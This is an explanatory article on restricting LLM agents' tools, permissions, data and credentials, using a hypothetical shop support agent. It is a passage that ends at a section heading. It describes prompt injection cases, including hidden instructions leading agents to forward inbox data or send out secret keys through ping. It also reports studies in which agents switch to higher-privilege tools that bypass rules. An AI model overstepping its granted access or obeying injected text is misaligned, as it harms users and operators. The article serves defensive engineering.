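# Limiting tool permissions and call rates for LLM agents before adding monitoring

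## Agents, tools and the principle of least privilege

A large language model (LLM) on its own produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. In an LLM agent, software carries out actions based on that text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic computing as AI models that work on a user's behalf by calling tools in a loop. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model use, such as a database query, a web browser or a command line. Businesses already run agents that write code and answer customers. The damage an agent can do depends on what its tools can reach. The people who deploy it can limit that reach, or they can monitor what the agent does and intervene. Which to build first depends partly on ideas that computer security developed long before language models existed.

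### One tool call from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs an agent that answers support tickets and issues refunds. The developer built it in a hurry. The agent has a tool that can run any SQL command in the shop's database (SQL is the standard language for querying and changing databases). It connects with an administrator key that several of the shop's other programs share. The agent can also reach any address on the internet, and there is no limit on the number of calls it makes. The shop's payment software pays out whatever appears in the refunds table. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and she wants her £40 back.

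1. The agent software assembles the model's input: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the ticket. The developer can already set a limit here, by leaving a tool out.
2. The model outputs text in a fixed format. The text names the SQL tool and gives a command that adds £40 to the refunds table. So far nothing has changed outside the model.
3. The software around the model reads this text and passes the call on. A policy engine, which is separate software that applies written rules, can sit at this point and refuse the call because of its tool, its arguments or the number of calls before it.
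4. The tool's own code runs. Code that can only refund one order at a time leaves less room for harm than code that forwards any SQL command. Network rules can also restrict where the tool connects.
5. The database checks what the key permits and changes the table. A narrower key would make it refuse most other commands.
6. The result goes back to the model as new text, and the loop repeats until the model outputs a final reply to the customer.

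The developer could also write "never refund more than £100" into the standing instructions. That would influence the model's output but not guarantee it, whereas a permission is a right that something outside the model enforces. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* in its list of LLM risks. The entry recommends that the systems behind the tools, rather than an LLM, decide whether to allow an action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives similar advice on human approvals for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent. It recommends enforcing them through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model that correctly denies access 99%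 of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can keep trying.

### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In the paper's opening example, an airline's reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers he can name, and a boarding agent can also print the whole passenger list. The airline may want to withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches a manager of the right rank.

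Saltzer and Schroeder justify the principle mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it reduces interactions among privileged programs, so investigators have fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Both reasons apply even when there is no attacker. A support agent that deletes an order because it misread a ticket does the same damage as one that an attacker manipulated into deleting it.

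Least privilege doesn't specify what happens to a request that nobody anticipated. Saltzer and Schroeder address this with *fail-safe defaults*, an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, under which the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. Users complain when a designer forgets to grant them access, but if the system allows access by default and the designer forgets to forbid something, normal use may never expose the gap. This arrangement is now called an allowlist with deny by default. It depends on another principle, *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object.

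The shop violates the principle of least privilege by giving its agent access to the whole database. The agent only needs to read one customer's orders, refund no more than the price of a faulty item, and reply to that customer.

### Why agents strain the principle

Least privilege assumes that somebody knows the job in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this is true of Android apps. A developer writes an app for a fixed set of tasks and picks its permissions from a list, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no such program. It receives its task in natural language while it is running, and the next instruction may change that task.

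Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should have permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box, with no access to anything else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs the comment box. The software could wipe the agent's context and work out fresh permissions, which is secure but loses everything the agent has gathered. It could also keep the context, but then it would be setting new permissions while the context contains text from strangers. They treat this as an open research problem.

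Developers often sidestep the problem by granting agents every permission. Christodorescu and colleagues report that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them, though they give no figures for how common this is. The remedy they quote from OpenAI's documentation relies on users to enable only the connectors (links to outside services) that the current task needs.

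All this is a bigger problem for a general assistant than for the shop. A support agent's job hardly changes from ticket to ticket, apart from which customer it concerns, and a manager could describe it in a few lines. Most of the excess permissions in the shop's set-up come from haste, and ordinary engineering can remove them.

Limiting permissions is harder when several agents work together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one by one can miss what they allow in combination. Suppose the support agent could only write notes on an order, and a finance agent paid refunds based on those notes. Each would have only the permissions its task needs, but anyone who steered the support agent could move money. Parisel's method looks for pairs of agents where one can write what the other reads, or where the two can exchange messages. It measures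 how far apart their permissions lie in the organisation, giving extra weight to sensitive resources, and flags the pair if the result passes a threshold that the security team sets. Parisel offers this screening tool as a supplement to ordinary access control. A flag shows only that influence between the two agents is possible.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads. The agent may then follow them as if they came from its user. OWASP describes a personal assistant that summarises its owner's incoming email. An attacker sends a message with instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker's address. The attack works because the mail tool can send as well as read.

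Developers can train models to ignore instructions that arrive as data. This helps, but Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that it can ever be enough. Attackers have already found wordings that get past such training. A more basic problem is that agents are useful because they act on what they read, so a malicious command planted in a web page can influence an agent in the same way as legitimate instructions for using a service.

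In the older confused deputy problem, someone tricks a program into using its authority to do something they have no permission to do themselves. Hardy (1988) named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, published in *Operating Systems Review*. The story, which Hardy calls nearly true, took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, because it kept usage statistics there, according to a summary from EPFL, the Swiss technical university. The billing file was in the same directory, and one user who had no right to change it named it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write to the file, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing data, according to *The Confused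 Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture.

The shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler. A customer has no right to the last fifty orders and their delivery addresses, but the agent can retrieve them because it uses an administrator key and the database checks only the key. The customer might get them simply by asking openly in the ticket. An attacker who steers the agent through prompt injection gains the use of its surplus authority.

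Excess privilege does not explain every attack. Christodorescu and colleagues matched eleven attacks on real agent products with the security principles each one broke. By their account, six broke least privilege. In one of the six, instructions in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and send them out through `ping`, a command that looks up a network address and tests the connection to it. Claude Code asked for human approval before many network commands but mistakenly let `ping` run without it. All eleven attacks broke another principle, secure information flow, which governs where data may come from and where it may go. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the counts do not measure how often attacks in general break either principle. Still, they did not list excess privilege among the failures in five of the eleven, so a developer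 who only trimmed permissions should expect some attacks to get through.

### Action space and autonomy

OWASP calls the fault in the mailbox case *excessive agency* and traces it to one or more of three causes. Excessive functionality means that a tool can do things the job does not require, such as sending mail when the job is to summarise it. Excessive permissions means that the account behind the tool has too many rights, as when a tool that should only read a database logs in with an account that can also change and delete records. Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact action goes ahead without an independent check. For the mailbox, the respective remedies are a tool that contains only reading functions, a read-only login, and a rule that the owner presses "send" on every draft.

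Functionality and permissions are easy to confuse. If the shop replaced its SQL tool with a small refund function but kept the administrator key, it would have limited the tool's functionality but not its permissions. A bug in the refund function could still expose the whole database.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the list, for which OWASP (2026) drew on research into thousands of real-world incidents. The rise is based at least partly on opinion, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners thought the threat had grown considerably.

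IMDA draws a simpler line. An agent's *action space* is the range of actions it can take, which its tools and its permissions on those tools determine. Its *autonomy* is the degree to which it can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. OWASP's functionality and permissions both belong to the action space. (Parisel uses "autonomy" differently, for the authority that arises when one agent's permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence.) IMDA illustrates the distinction with a programming agent:

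| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files, needs approval to open one, cannot write or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, cannot write or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, tests it and deploys it independently |

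IMDA lists the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that determine how severe a failure is, and the agent's autonomy among those that determine how likely one is. A support agent that can refund only the price of the order in its ticket can lose the shop no more than that price on the ticket, however badly the model behaves. An agent that can refund any amount, but must ask an employee first, will probably make fewer bad refunds, but the worst of them could be very large.

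Requiring an employee's approval resembles another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, under which a lock needs two keys held by different people. Approval offers less protection when the employee doesn't check requests carefully. IMDA warns that constant approval requests lead to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the habit of trusting whatever the machine proposes.

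### Prevention and detection

If an agent's database key is narrowed to exclude a command, the database refuses that command and the record stays unchanged. Other measures let the action go ahead but help someone notice it. OWASP lists smaller tools, narrower permissions and human approval as ways to prevent excessive agency, and says that logging, monitoring and rate limits will not prevent it but can limit the damage. Rate limits fit awkwardly in the second group because they also block some actions. A cap of twenty refunds an hour blocks the twenty-first without anyone having to judge it, but allows the first twenty, good or bad. OWASP reasons that rate limits give monitoring more time to work.

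Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether detection could replace prevention, an idea they called *compromise recording*. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get the papers only by wrecking the cabinet, so the owner will know. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage, including the records of tampering. The shop has this weakness if it keeps its logs in the database that its agent administers. Storing the logs where the agent cannot write would protect them, but someone would still have to check them.

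Logging and monitoring need separate names, although IMDA lists "logging and monitoring" as a single component of an agent. Logging records what the agent did without evaluating it. In monitoring, people or software examine the agent's behaviour to detect harmful acts and respond to them. Monitoring usually needs logs, or at least a live view of the same events. Without monitoring, logs are useful mainly for working out afterwards what went wrong and who was responsible.

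Some monitors check a call before it runs and can block it, and IMDA's term "guardrails" covers checks before, during and after an action. But a monitor that flags suspicious queries will sometimes be wrong, whereas a database key without read access to the customer table prevents every attempt to read it. Checking a call only after it runs also leaves less time to prevent harm. IMDA observes that agents make decisions so quickly that oversight struggles to detect and stop unauthorised actions before they cause harm. If the shop's agent copies the customer table to an outside address on a Saturday night, an employee who reads the log on Monday can warn the customers but cannot get the data back.

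## Which tools and operations an agent can use

The shop's agent can copy the whole customer table because its SQL tool runs any command the model writes. Removing the tool would prevent this, but the agent needs it to look up orders and issue refunds. Most useful restrictions fall between full access and no access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents receive authority to act. It defines least privilege for agents at five levels: the tools an agent can see, whether its current step needs the tool it picks, the arguments it passes, the data that comes back, and the authority a sub-agent inherits.

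### The five levels

An agent's tool inventory is the set of tools that the software describes to the model. The support agent doesn't need a tool that resets staff passwords, so the developer can leave that tool out of the inventory. The software must also refuse calls to tools outside the inventory, because otherwise a model that happened to output the right name could still run one. Surapani and colleagues warn that restricting the inventory alone leaves each remaining tool as powerful as before. For example, the shop's agent has very few tools, but one of them can erase the database.

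When the agent calls a tool, the software checks whether the current step requires it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent that writes its whole plan before it reads anything from outside. A separate component then carries out the plan, with access only to the tool for the current step. If the first step adds up a cost and the second emails the result, the agent can't send an email during the first step, whatever text it reads. Outside text therefore can't change the sequence of steps, but it can still affect their content. For example, if the plan is to summarise a web page and email the summary to the chief executive, an attacker who controls the page can get a phishing message into that email.

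Two calls to the same refund tool can differ by thousands of pounds, so the software also needs to check arguments. Another problem is that arguments can contain sensitive data the tool doesn't need. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) found such data in 81% to 88% of tool calls by three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Even with explicit privacy instructions, 36% to 76% of calls contained it. Some of it is hard to recognise, such as the name of a cancer hospital, which implies a diagnosis. Li and Xu's software intercepts each call and rewrites its arguments, for example by deleting a detail or making it more general. With an optional language-model check on free text, it reduced the exposure by 85.1% to 95.6% in tests with live models.

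The data a tool returns becomes input for every later step. An order lookup that returns the item, its price and the delivery date gives the support agent enough to assess most refunds. If the lookup also returns the customer's address, the agent could repeat the address to whoever wrote the ticket.

When an agent passes part of a task to a sub-agent, it can fail to pass on the task's restrictions. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the original task's read-only limit. The sub-agent holds a valid credential, so the payment goes through. A sub-agent should therefore receive only the authority its subtask requires, even if the agent above it has more.

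### Replacing the SQL tool

Suppose the developer replaces the shop's SQL tool with two functions. `look_up_order` takes an order number and returns the item, the price, the delivery date and any earlier refunds. `refund_order` takes an order number and an amount. It adds the amount to any earlier refunds on that order and rejects the request if the total would exceed £50 or what the customer paid, so splitting a large refund into several small ones doesn't get around the limit. Both functions still use SQL internally, but the developer wrote the queries and the model only supplies the values.

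| Request | With the SQL tool | With the two functions |
|---|---|---|
| Refund £40 for the broken kettle | Possible | Possible |
| Delete an order or change its price | Possible | Impossible |
| Copy the customer table in one command | Possible | Impossible |
| Refund £5,000 on one order | Possible | Impossible |
| Refund a faulty £180 coffee machine in full | Possible | An employee has to do it |
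| Correct a mistyped delivery address | Possible | An employee has to do it |
| Find everyone who bought a kettle from the same faulty batch | Possible | An employee has to do it |
| Refund £40 on a stranger's order | Possible | Still possible |

The agent can still reach the stranger's order because the model supplies the order number. It could also read ten thousand orders by calling `look_up_order` with ten thousand different numbers. The developer can prevent this by making the software take the customer's identity from the account that opened the ticket, and making both functions reject orders that belong to anyone else. The wording of a ticket then can't change whose orders the agent reaches. A customer who lies about a broken kettle may still get a £40 refund, since the agent is permitted to issue it.

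How much the lost work matters depends on how many tickets concern expensive items. If one in fifty does, an employee can easily handle those. If a third do, the developer should probably raise the limit or add a function that prepares a larger refund for an employee to confirm. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that sensitive tools support previews, confirmation and rollback, and that every tool declare its inputs, outputs, side effects and level of risk. Each new function takes a programmer's time, though, and none will help with a request nobody foresaw. A general tool like the SQL tool can often handle such a request, which is the main reason to want one.

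The two functions also separate reading from writing. A read operation returns records without changing them, while a write operation changes them. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) adds a "create" operation, because an agent often needs to add records but not change or delete existing ones. For example, `refund_order` can add a line to the refunds table but cannot edit existing lines. Read-only access can still do serious harm, for example if a customer table is leaked.

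### Leaving both tools in place

The developer might keep the SQL tool for unusual requests and tell the model to use the narrow functions whenever they are enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models make this choice, using 544 generated scenarios in eight domains, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. In each scenario, the agent had a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six could complete the task alone. Two language models checked this for every scenario, and human reviewers then rechecked it.

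The researchers also made the lower-privilege tools unreliable. The first call to each returned a temporary fault, such as a connection error, but the second succeeded. The higher-privilege tools worked on the first call. The agent had five turns, and the researchers counted its choice as over-privileged if it used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege tools.

Six of the eleven models chose a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The temporary faults made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

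In one scenario, the user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error message with an instruction to try again because the service was briefly unavailable. The agent, running on Qwen3-4B, switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules. Another higher-privilege tool in the scenario inserted records directly with SQL, much like the shop's tool.

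Yang and colleagues then tried to correct the behaviour in three small Qwen3 models. They first added instructions to prefer tools with minimal privileges, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. The instructions lowered the rate, but had less effect after the lower-privilege tools failed.

Training worked better. The researchers showed the models examples of restrained tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with lower-privilege tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell to 27.02%. For Qwen3-4B it ended at 39.71%, and for a version that reasons before answering, at 18.93%. The models kept at least 95.8% of their earlier scores on tests of general ability.

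Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to be a substitute for limiting tool permissions. AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse harmful requests, cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate at which the model chose tools with more privileges than it needed rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

These results support removing the broad tool wherever a narrow one does the job. Even the best of the trained models chose a broader tool in nearly one scenario in five. Removing the higher-privilege tools would have prevented this without making any task impossible, because Yang and colleagues built the scenarios so that the narrow tools would suffice. Their study therefore doesn't show how much work a business would lose on tasks that only the broad tool can do. The rates also don't predict how often deployed agents would overreach, because real tools don't fail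 on every first call.

Nobody was attacking the agents in these scenarios, so even a rate of accidental overreach below 10%, which a developer might accept from one of the better models, is weak evidence of how the shop's agent would handle a malicious ticket. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports on 500 prompt injection attempts against each of four models in each of two agent designs. Carefully crafted attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average when the agent decided one step at a time, and 79.05% of the time when it planned first. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they are better at following complex instructions. It is safer to have an employee run the occasional SQL command.

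### Causal gating

A risky tool can't be removed if the task will eventually need it. Part of the support agent's job, for example, is to issue refunds. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes hiding such a tool until the point in the task where it is necessary and authorised, a method called risk-aware causal gating.

Every tool has a written contract, which lists the facts that must hold before the tool can run, the facts it will establish, its cost, its risk level and any authorisation it requires. Tools that only read are low risk, and tools that make reversible changes are medium risk. Tools that move money, delete things or send something to other people are high risk. The software keeps a record of the facts established so far, and it has a definition of the goal. Before each step it works as follows:

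1. If the record shows that the agent has reached the goal, the software offers no tools.
2. Otherwise, it searches for the sequence of tools that leads to the goal with the lowest score, counting both cost and risk.
3. From the start of that sequence, it selects the tools that can run now.
4. It removes any medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorisation is missing from the record.
5. If nothing is left, it offers the lowest-risk trusted tool that can establish the missing authorisation. If there is no such tool, it stops and requests help from a person.

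The score of a sequence π is:

score(π) = Σ cᵢ + λ Σ risk(ρᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the cost of each tool, which was 1 in the experiments, and ρᵢ is its risk level, which carries a penalty of 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The operator chooses λ, which sets how heavily risk counts. With the default of λ = 2, a single high-risk call scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and a chain of four low-risk calls scores 4, so the software would choose the chain if both led to the same goal.

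In the shop, the contract for `refund_order` might require the fact "order found" and the authorisation "fault confirmed". When the kettle ticket arrives, the software offers the model only `look_up_order`. Once the model has found the order, the refund still lacks authorisation, so the software offers a tool that sends the customer's photo to an employee. It offers `refund_order` only after the employee confirms the fault. If the ticket contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund immediately, the agent cannot follow it at the lookup stage because it has no refund tool to call.

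Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 simulated tasks involving email, calendars and files, with a registry of 100 tools. For 80 of the tasks, they also planted malicious instructions, each worded three ways. Their first agent was a script that always followed these instructions if the necessary tool was visible.

| Tools the agent could see | Medium-risk and high-risk tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded |
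|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% |
| Ten tools chosen by keyword | 2.66 | 100% |
| Tools able to run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% |
| Tools the next step needed, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| Causal gating with λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every ordinary task under all five arrangements. Showing it only what the next step needed stopped three quarters of the attacks, and the authorisation check stopped the rest. But with λ set to 0.5, the software kept selecting a risky shortcut that it then blocked, and the agent failed half the tasks that required authorisation.

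Iyer and Babu repeated the last two arrangements with seven language models. For every model, attacks succeeded 25% of the time without the risk check and never with it. The test design probably explains much of this agreement. They had written a dangerous shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks, and every model called the dangerous tool whenever it was visible, which produced the 25%. The models probably had little chance to refuse, because they were forced to pick a tool at each step where the service allowed it, and the filter left few to pick from. With the risk check, no attack could succeed because the dangerous tool wasn't there to call. Gating also increased the text the models processed by about 17%.

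The method needs authorisations from a trusted source, and it is less clear that a business could supply them. When Iyer and Babu let planted text add an authorisation to the record, the attack success rate went back up to 25%. If the shop accepted a customer's word as confirmation of the fault, anyone could unlock the refund tool.

The software also needs a precise goal. Each test task came with one, but a real ticket is free text that must first be interpreted. Surapani and colleagues note a similar difficulty with PAuth, a system that derives permissions from a task's wording, because a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended.

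Once `refund_order` is visible, gating doesn't restrict the refund amount, so the function still needs its £50 limit. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method doesn't catch bad arguments or errors in the contracts. They also wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and haven't tested the method on anyone else's benchmark.

### Shells, code and browsers

A shell, a command line through which an agent can run other programs, is hard to restrict at almost every level. Many programming agents couldn't do most of their work without one. Gating would seldom hide it, because so many steps need it. Checking its arguments means checking the command, which may reveal very little. For example, `python fix.py` looks the same whether the script corrects a typo or uploads the customer table. *AGATE* (2026) points out that a check on the tool call may also miss effects that other processes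 produce later.

*ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web for a patch for a fault, downloads it, saves it as a script and runs it. Each step is sensible, but together they can run a stranger's code on the user's machine. A tool that executes code without a shell carries the same risk.

One response is to replace the shell with narrow functions, as the shop did with SQL. A programming agent might have one function that reads files in a single project and another that runs the project's tests. This works less well than it does for refunds because tests are programs, and if the agent can edit them, the function that runs them will execute any code the agent writes in them.

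The other response is to keep the shell but run it in a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network connections that a program can use. Surapani and colleagues observe that a sandbox may stop a command that erases the disk but cannot determine whether the user's task authorises transferring a particular file. The safety of a shell therefore depends heavily on the limits on data, credentials and destinations that the next section covers.

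*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues against relying on general-purpose agents at all. Better models and attack detection may help, but they will probably remain heuristic defenses that an attacker can get around. The paper recommends building agents for limited kinds of task, so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any consequential action. A programming agent built this way could still run commands, but a web page could not influence which ones.

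Browsers pose a similar problem, because one click can do anything the page allows. Sharma and Grossman's AC4A system attaches permissions to the resources behind the page. Each application defines its resources as a hierarchy, such as a calendar divided into years, months and days. A permission combines one part of the hierarchy with an operation, such as reading June 2026.

When an agent calls the calendar's API, a function that the application provides uses the call's arguments to work out which permissions it needs. AC4A refuses the call unless the user has granted all of them. For web pages, a configuration file links parts of each page to the same resources that the API permissions cover. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A puts dark boxes over the parts that the agent has no permission for.

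Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June 2026 could see that month but not July, and it couldn't add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but couldn't book flight DL 1847 until the user permitted that booking. The same permissions applied whether the agent used APIs or a browser. The researchers wrote the Outlook configuration without Microsoft's help, so it is possible to limit a browser agent's access to a site without the owner's involvement.

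The AC4A paper does not measure resistance to attacks, how often agents finish ordinary work under these restrictions, or how often a box covering part of a page hides something the agent needs. The blocked requests in its tests were triggered by hand. The paper describes maintaining the configuration files as the most significant practical limitation, since a change to Outlook's page could make AC4A block legitimate access or allow unauthorised access. Parts of a page that no rule mentions stay visible, which is the opposite of deny by default. Permissions also last until the user removes them. If a user grants write access to a date so that the agent can move one meeting, the agent can also delete another meeting on the same day.

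AC4A cannot easily express a limit on an amount either. To allow purchases under $200, an application would have to define them as a separate resource. Putting the shop's £50 limit in the refund function is simpler. Where a service offers an API, a developer can restrict an agent more precisely by giving it a small function that calls the API than by giving it a browser.

### When two harmless tools combine

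Restricting each tool separately can still leave a dangerous combination. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one tool that reads files and another that sends web requests. Each passes its own security check, but an agent with both can read an internal document and post it to an outside server.

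The same could happen in the shop. Suppose `look_up_order` returned the delivery address, and the agent replied to tickets with a function that could email anyone. An attacker who steered the agent could have it look up an order and send the customer's address to a stranger. The developer could prevent this by either leaving the address out of the lookup or restricting the reply function to the customer who opened the ticket.

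Schneider and colleagues cite tests by Wu and colleagues on 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. Of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities, 302 appeared only when the agent used more than one tool, so a reviewer who tried each tool alone would have missed them. Harm also doesn't always require a tool that sends data out. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer relationships that are not disclosed in any one of these sources.

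To catch dangerous combinations of tools, Schneider and colleagues give each tool a policy that states, among other things, the most sensitive data it handles and whether it can send data out. Before a session starts, their software combines the policies of all the session's tools and applies the strictest rule on each point. In the default mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data that any tool in the session handles. A looser mode drops this requirement but still prohibits combining confidential data with a tool that sends data outside the organisation.

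With 16 policies covering 32 tools, the default mode blocked 79.2% of all possible pairs of policies and 95.5% of all groups of three. The looser mode blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. These figures include combinations that nobody would want, so they don't measure how much real work would be blocked, but an agent with many varied tools would probably be blocked often. The support agent has only its lookup, refund and reply functions, which form three pairs that the developer can check by hand.

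## Which data, credentials and destinations an agent can reach

The shop's two new functions still log in with the administrator key, and the agent's software can still connect to any internet address. The developer can restrict both and reduce how much customer data the model reads.

### Filtering data before the model reads it

The safest place to enforce a customer's access rights is in the query that fetches the data, because the model can't reveal a record it never receives. When a customer asks about her orders, the database should return only the rows with her account number.

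Search tools need the same treatment. Suppose the support agent can search old tickets to see how employees dealt with similar faults. Those tickets contain other people's names, addresses and complaints. The tool should exclude every ticket the customer has no right to see before it searches. That leaves only her own earlier tickets, so if the shop wants the agent to use other cases, an employee has to write them up as help articles.

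Redaction removes individual fields from a record. Sometimes the software can return an answer instead of the data. If the agent only needs to know whether an order arrived within the last 30 days, the lookup can return "yes" without the date. Free text is harder to redact, because a simple pattern search will usually find a card number but may miss a mention of an illness.

Some agents also save notes between conversations. If all customers' notes go into one store, a detail from one customer's ticket can turn up in another customer's ticket. A malicious customer could also plant a note that refunds need no proof. The storage software should file each note under the account that opened the ticket and return only that account's notes. A planted note could then affect only the attacker's own later tickets.

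### AgentSandbox

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, propose a design called AgentSandbox for personal assistants that know a lot about their users. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile, including card numbers and contacts, and never deals with outside services. A new "ephemeral" agent carries out each task, and the software discards it afterwards. A task runs as follows:

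1. The user gives the task to the persistent agent, which retrieves the relevant parts of the profile.
2. A data minimiser passes on only what the task needs. If a disclosure seems unjustified, the system may ask the user to justify it.
3. The ephemeral agent contacts outside services, such as a flight search.
4. A firewall with fixed rules converts incoming text into an expected format and checks outgoing messages for sensitive data.
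5. A response filter checks the result before the persistent agent receives it.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris. A compromised hotel service tries to obtain her social security number, but the ephemeral agent can't reveal it because the data minimiser never passed it on. A compromised flight search returns a note with an instruction to pay the attacker $500. The firewall blocks the note because it doesn't fit the expected format.

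Zhang and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The agents used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Each attack was a message that told the agent to do something malicious before the user's task. These are averages across the four kinds of task:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
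|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.81% | 58.84% | 44.35% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 85.75% | 68.33% | 27.33% |
| Having the model choose its tools in advance | 71.24% | 60.10% | 8.90% |
| Stopping the agent when a classifier detects an injection | 36.58% | 18.50% | 6.79% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.00% | 65.04% | 4.34% |

(The paper's text gives 58.84% as the success rate of attacks without a defence, but in its detailed results this is the share of tasks completed under attack.)

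AgentSandbox prevented about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and on average the agent completed nearly as much ordinary work as it did without a defence. The loss was larger in banking, where the agent under attack completed 67.36% of tasks with AgentSandbox and 78.47% with no defence. The comparison tests all the components together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from minimising data.

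Zhang and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. They used one fixed style of attack, whereas a real attacker would try other wordings. The data minimiser also follows prompts that the software adjusts by trial and error, so it offers a weaker guarantee than a database permission. AgentSandbox separates the tasks of one user, but the shop needs to separate its customers from each other, which a database can do more simply with an account number.

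### Whose identity the agent uses

A database can apply the right person's permissions only if it can identify who is making the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised. It advises security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for. An agent can connect under its user's login, a shared service account or an identity of its own.

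An agent that uses the user's login can't reach anything the user can't. But most users have far more access than any one task needs, and the agent's actions appear in the logs as the user's. Dataconomy (2025) describes an attack called CamoLeak on GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. An attacker hid instructions in an invisible comment on a pull request (a proposed code change). When a developer with access to private code asked Copilot for help, Copilot read the hidden text and acted with that developer's permissions. The attacker could obtain source code and passwords this way until GitHub fixed the flaw.

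A service account is an account for software rather than a person. The shop's administrator key works like a service account that several programs share, so the database can't identify which program is connecting or which customer it is serving. The shop also can't cut off the agent without cutting off the other programs.

If the agent has its own identity, the shop can give it narrow permissions, find its actions in the logs and switch it off separately. However, an agent that may read every order can still read a stranger's order for whoever asks. The remedy is a rule that an agent acting for someone may do only what both of them are allowed to do:

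permitted actions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions

An agent acting for a user may read only the overlap (∩) of what the user may read and what the agent may read. If an employee may read sales and payroll records, and the agent may read sales and stock records, the agent may read only sales records when acting for that employee. The system that holds the records has to receive both identities, and it needs to get the user's identity from the login software, not from the model.

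The rule can give an agent less access than its task requires, or more. The shop's customers can look up their own orders but not issue refunds, so an agent acting only for a customer could only request one. To issue the refund, the agent needs separate permission from the shop, which the shop can limit to that customer's orders. In contrast, if a developer and an assistant are both allowed to read every private project, the rule lets the assistant read all of them to answer a question about one.

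### Short-lived credentials and the Drift theft

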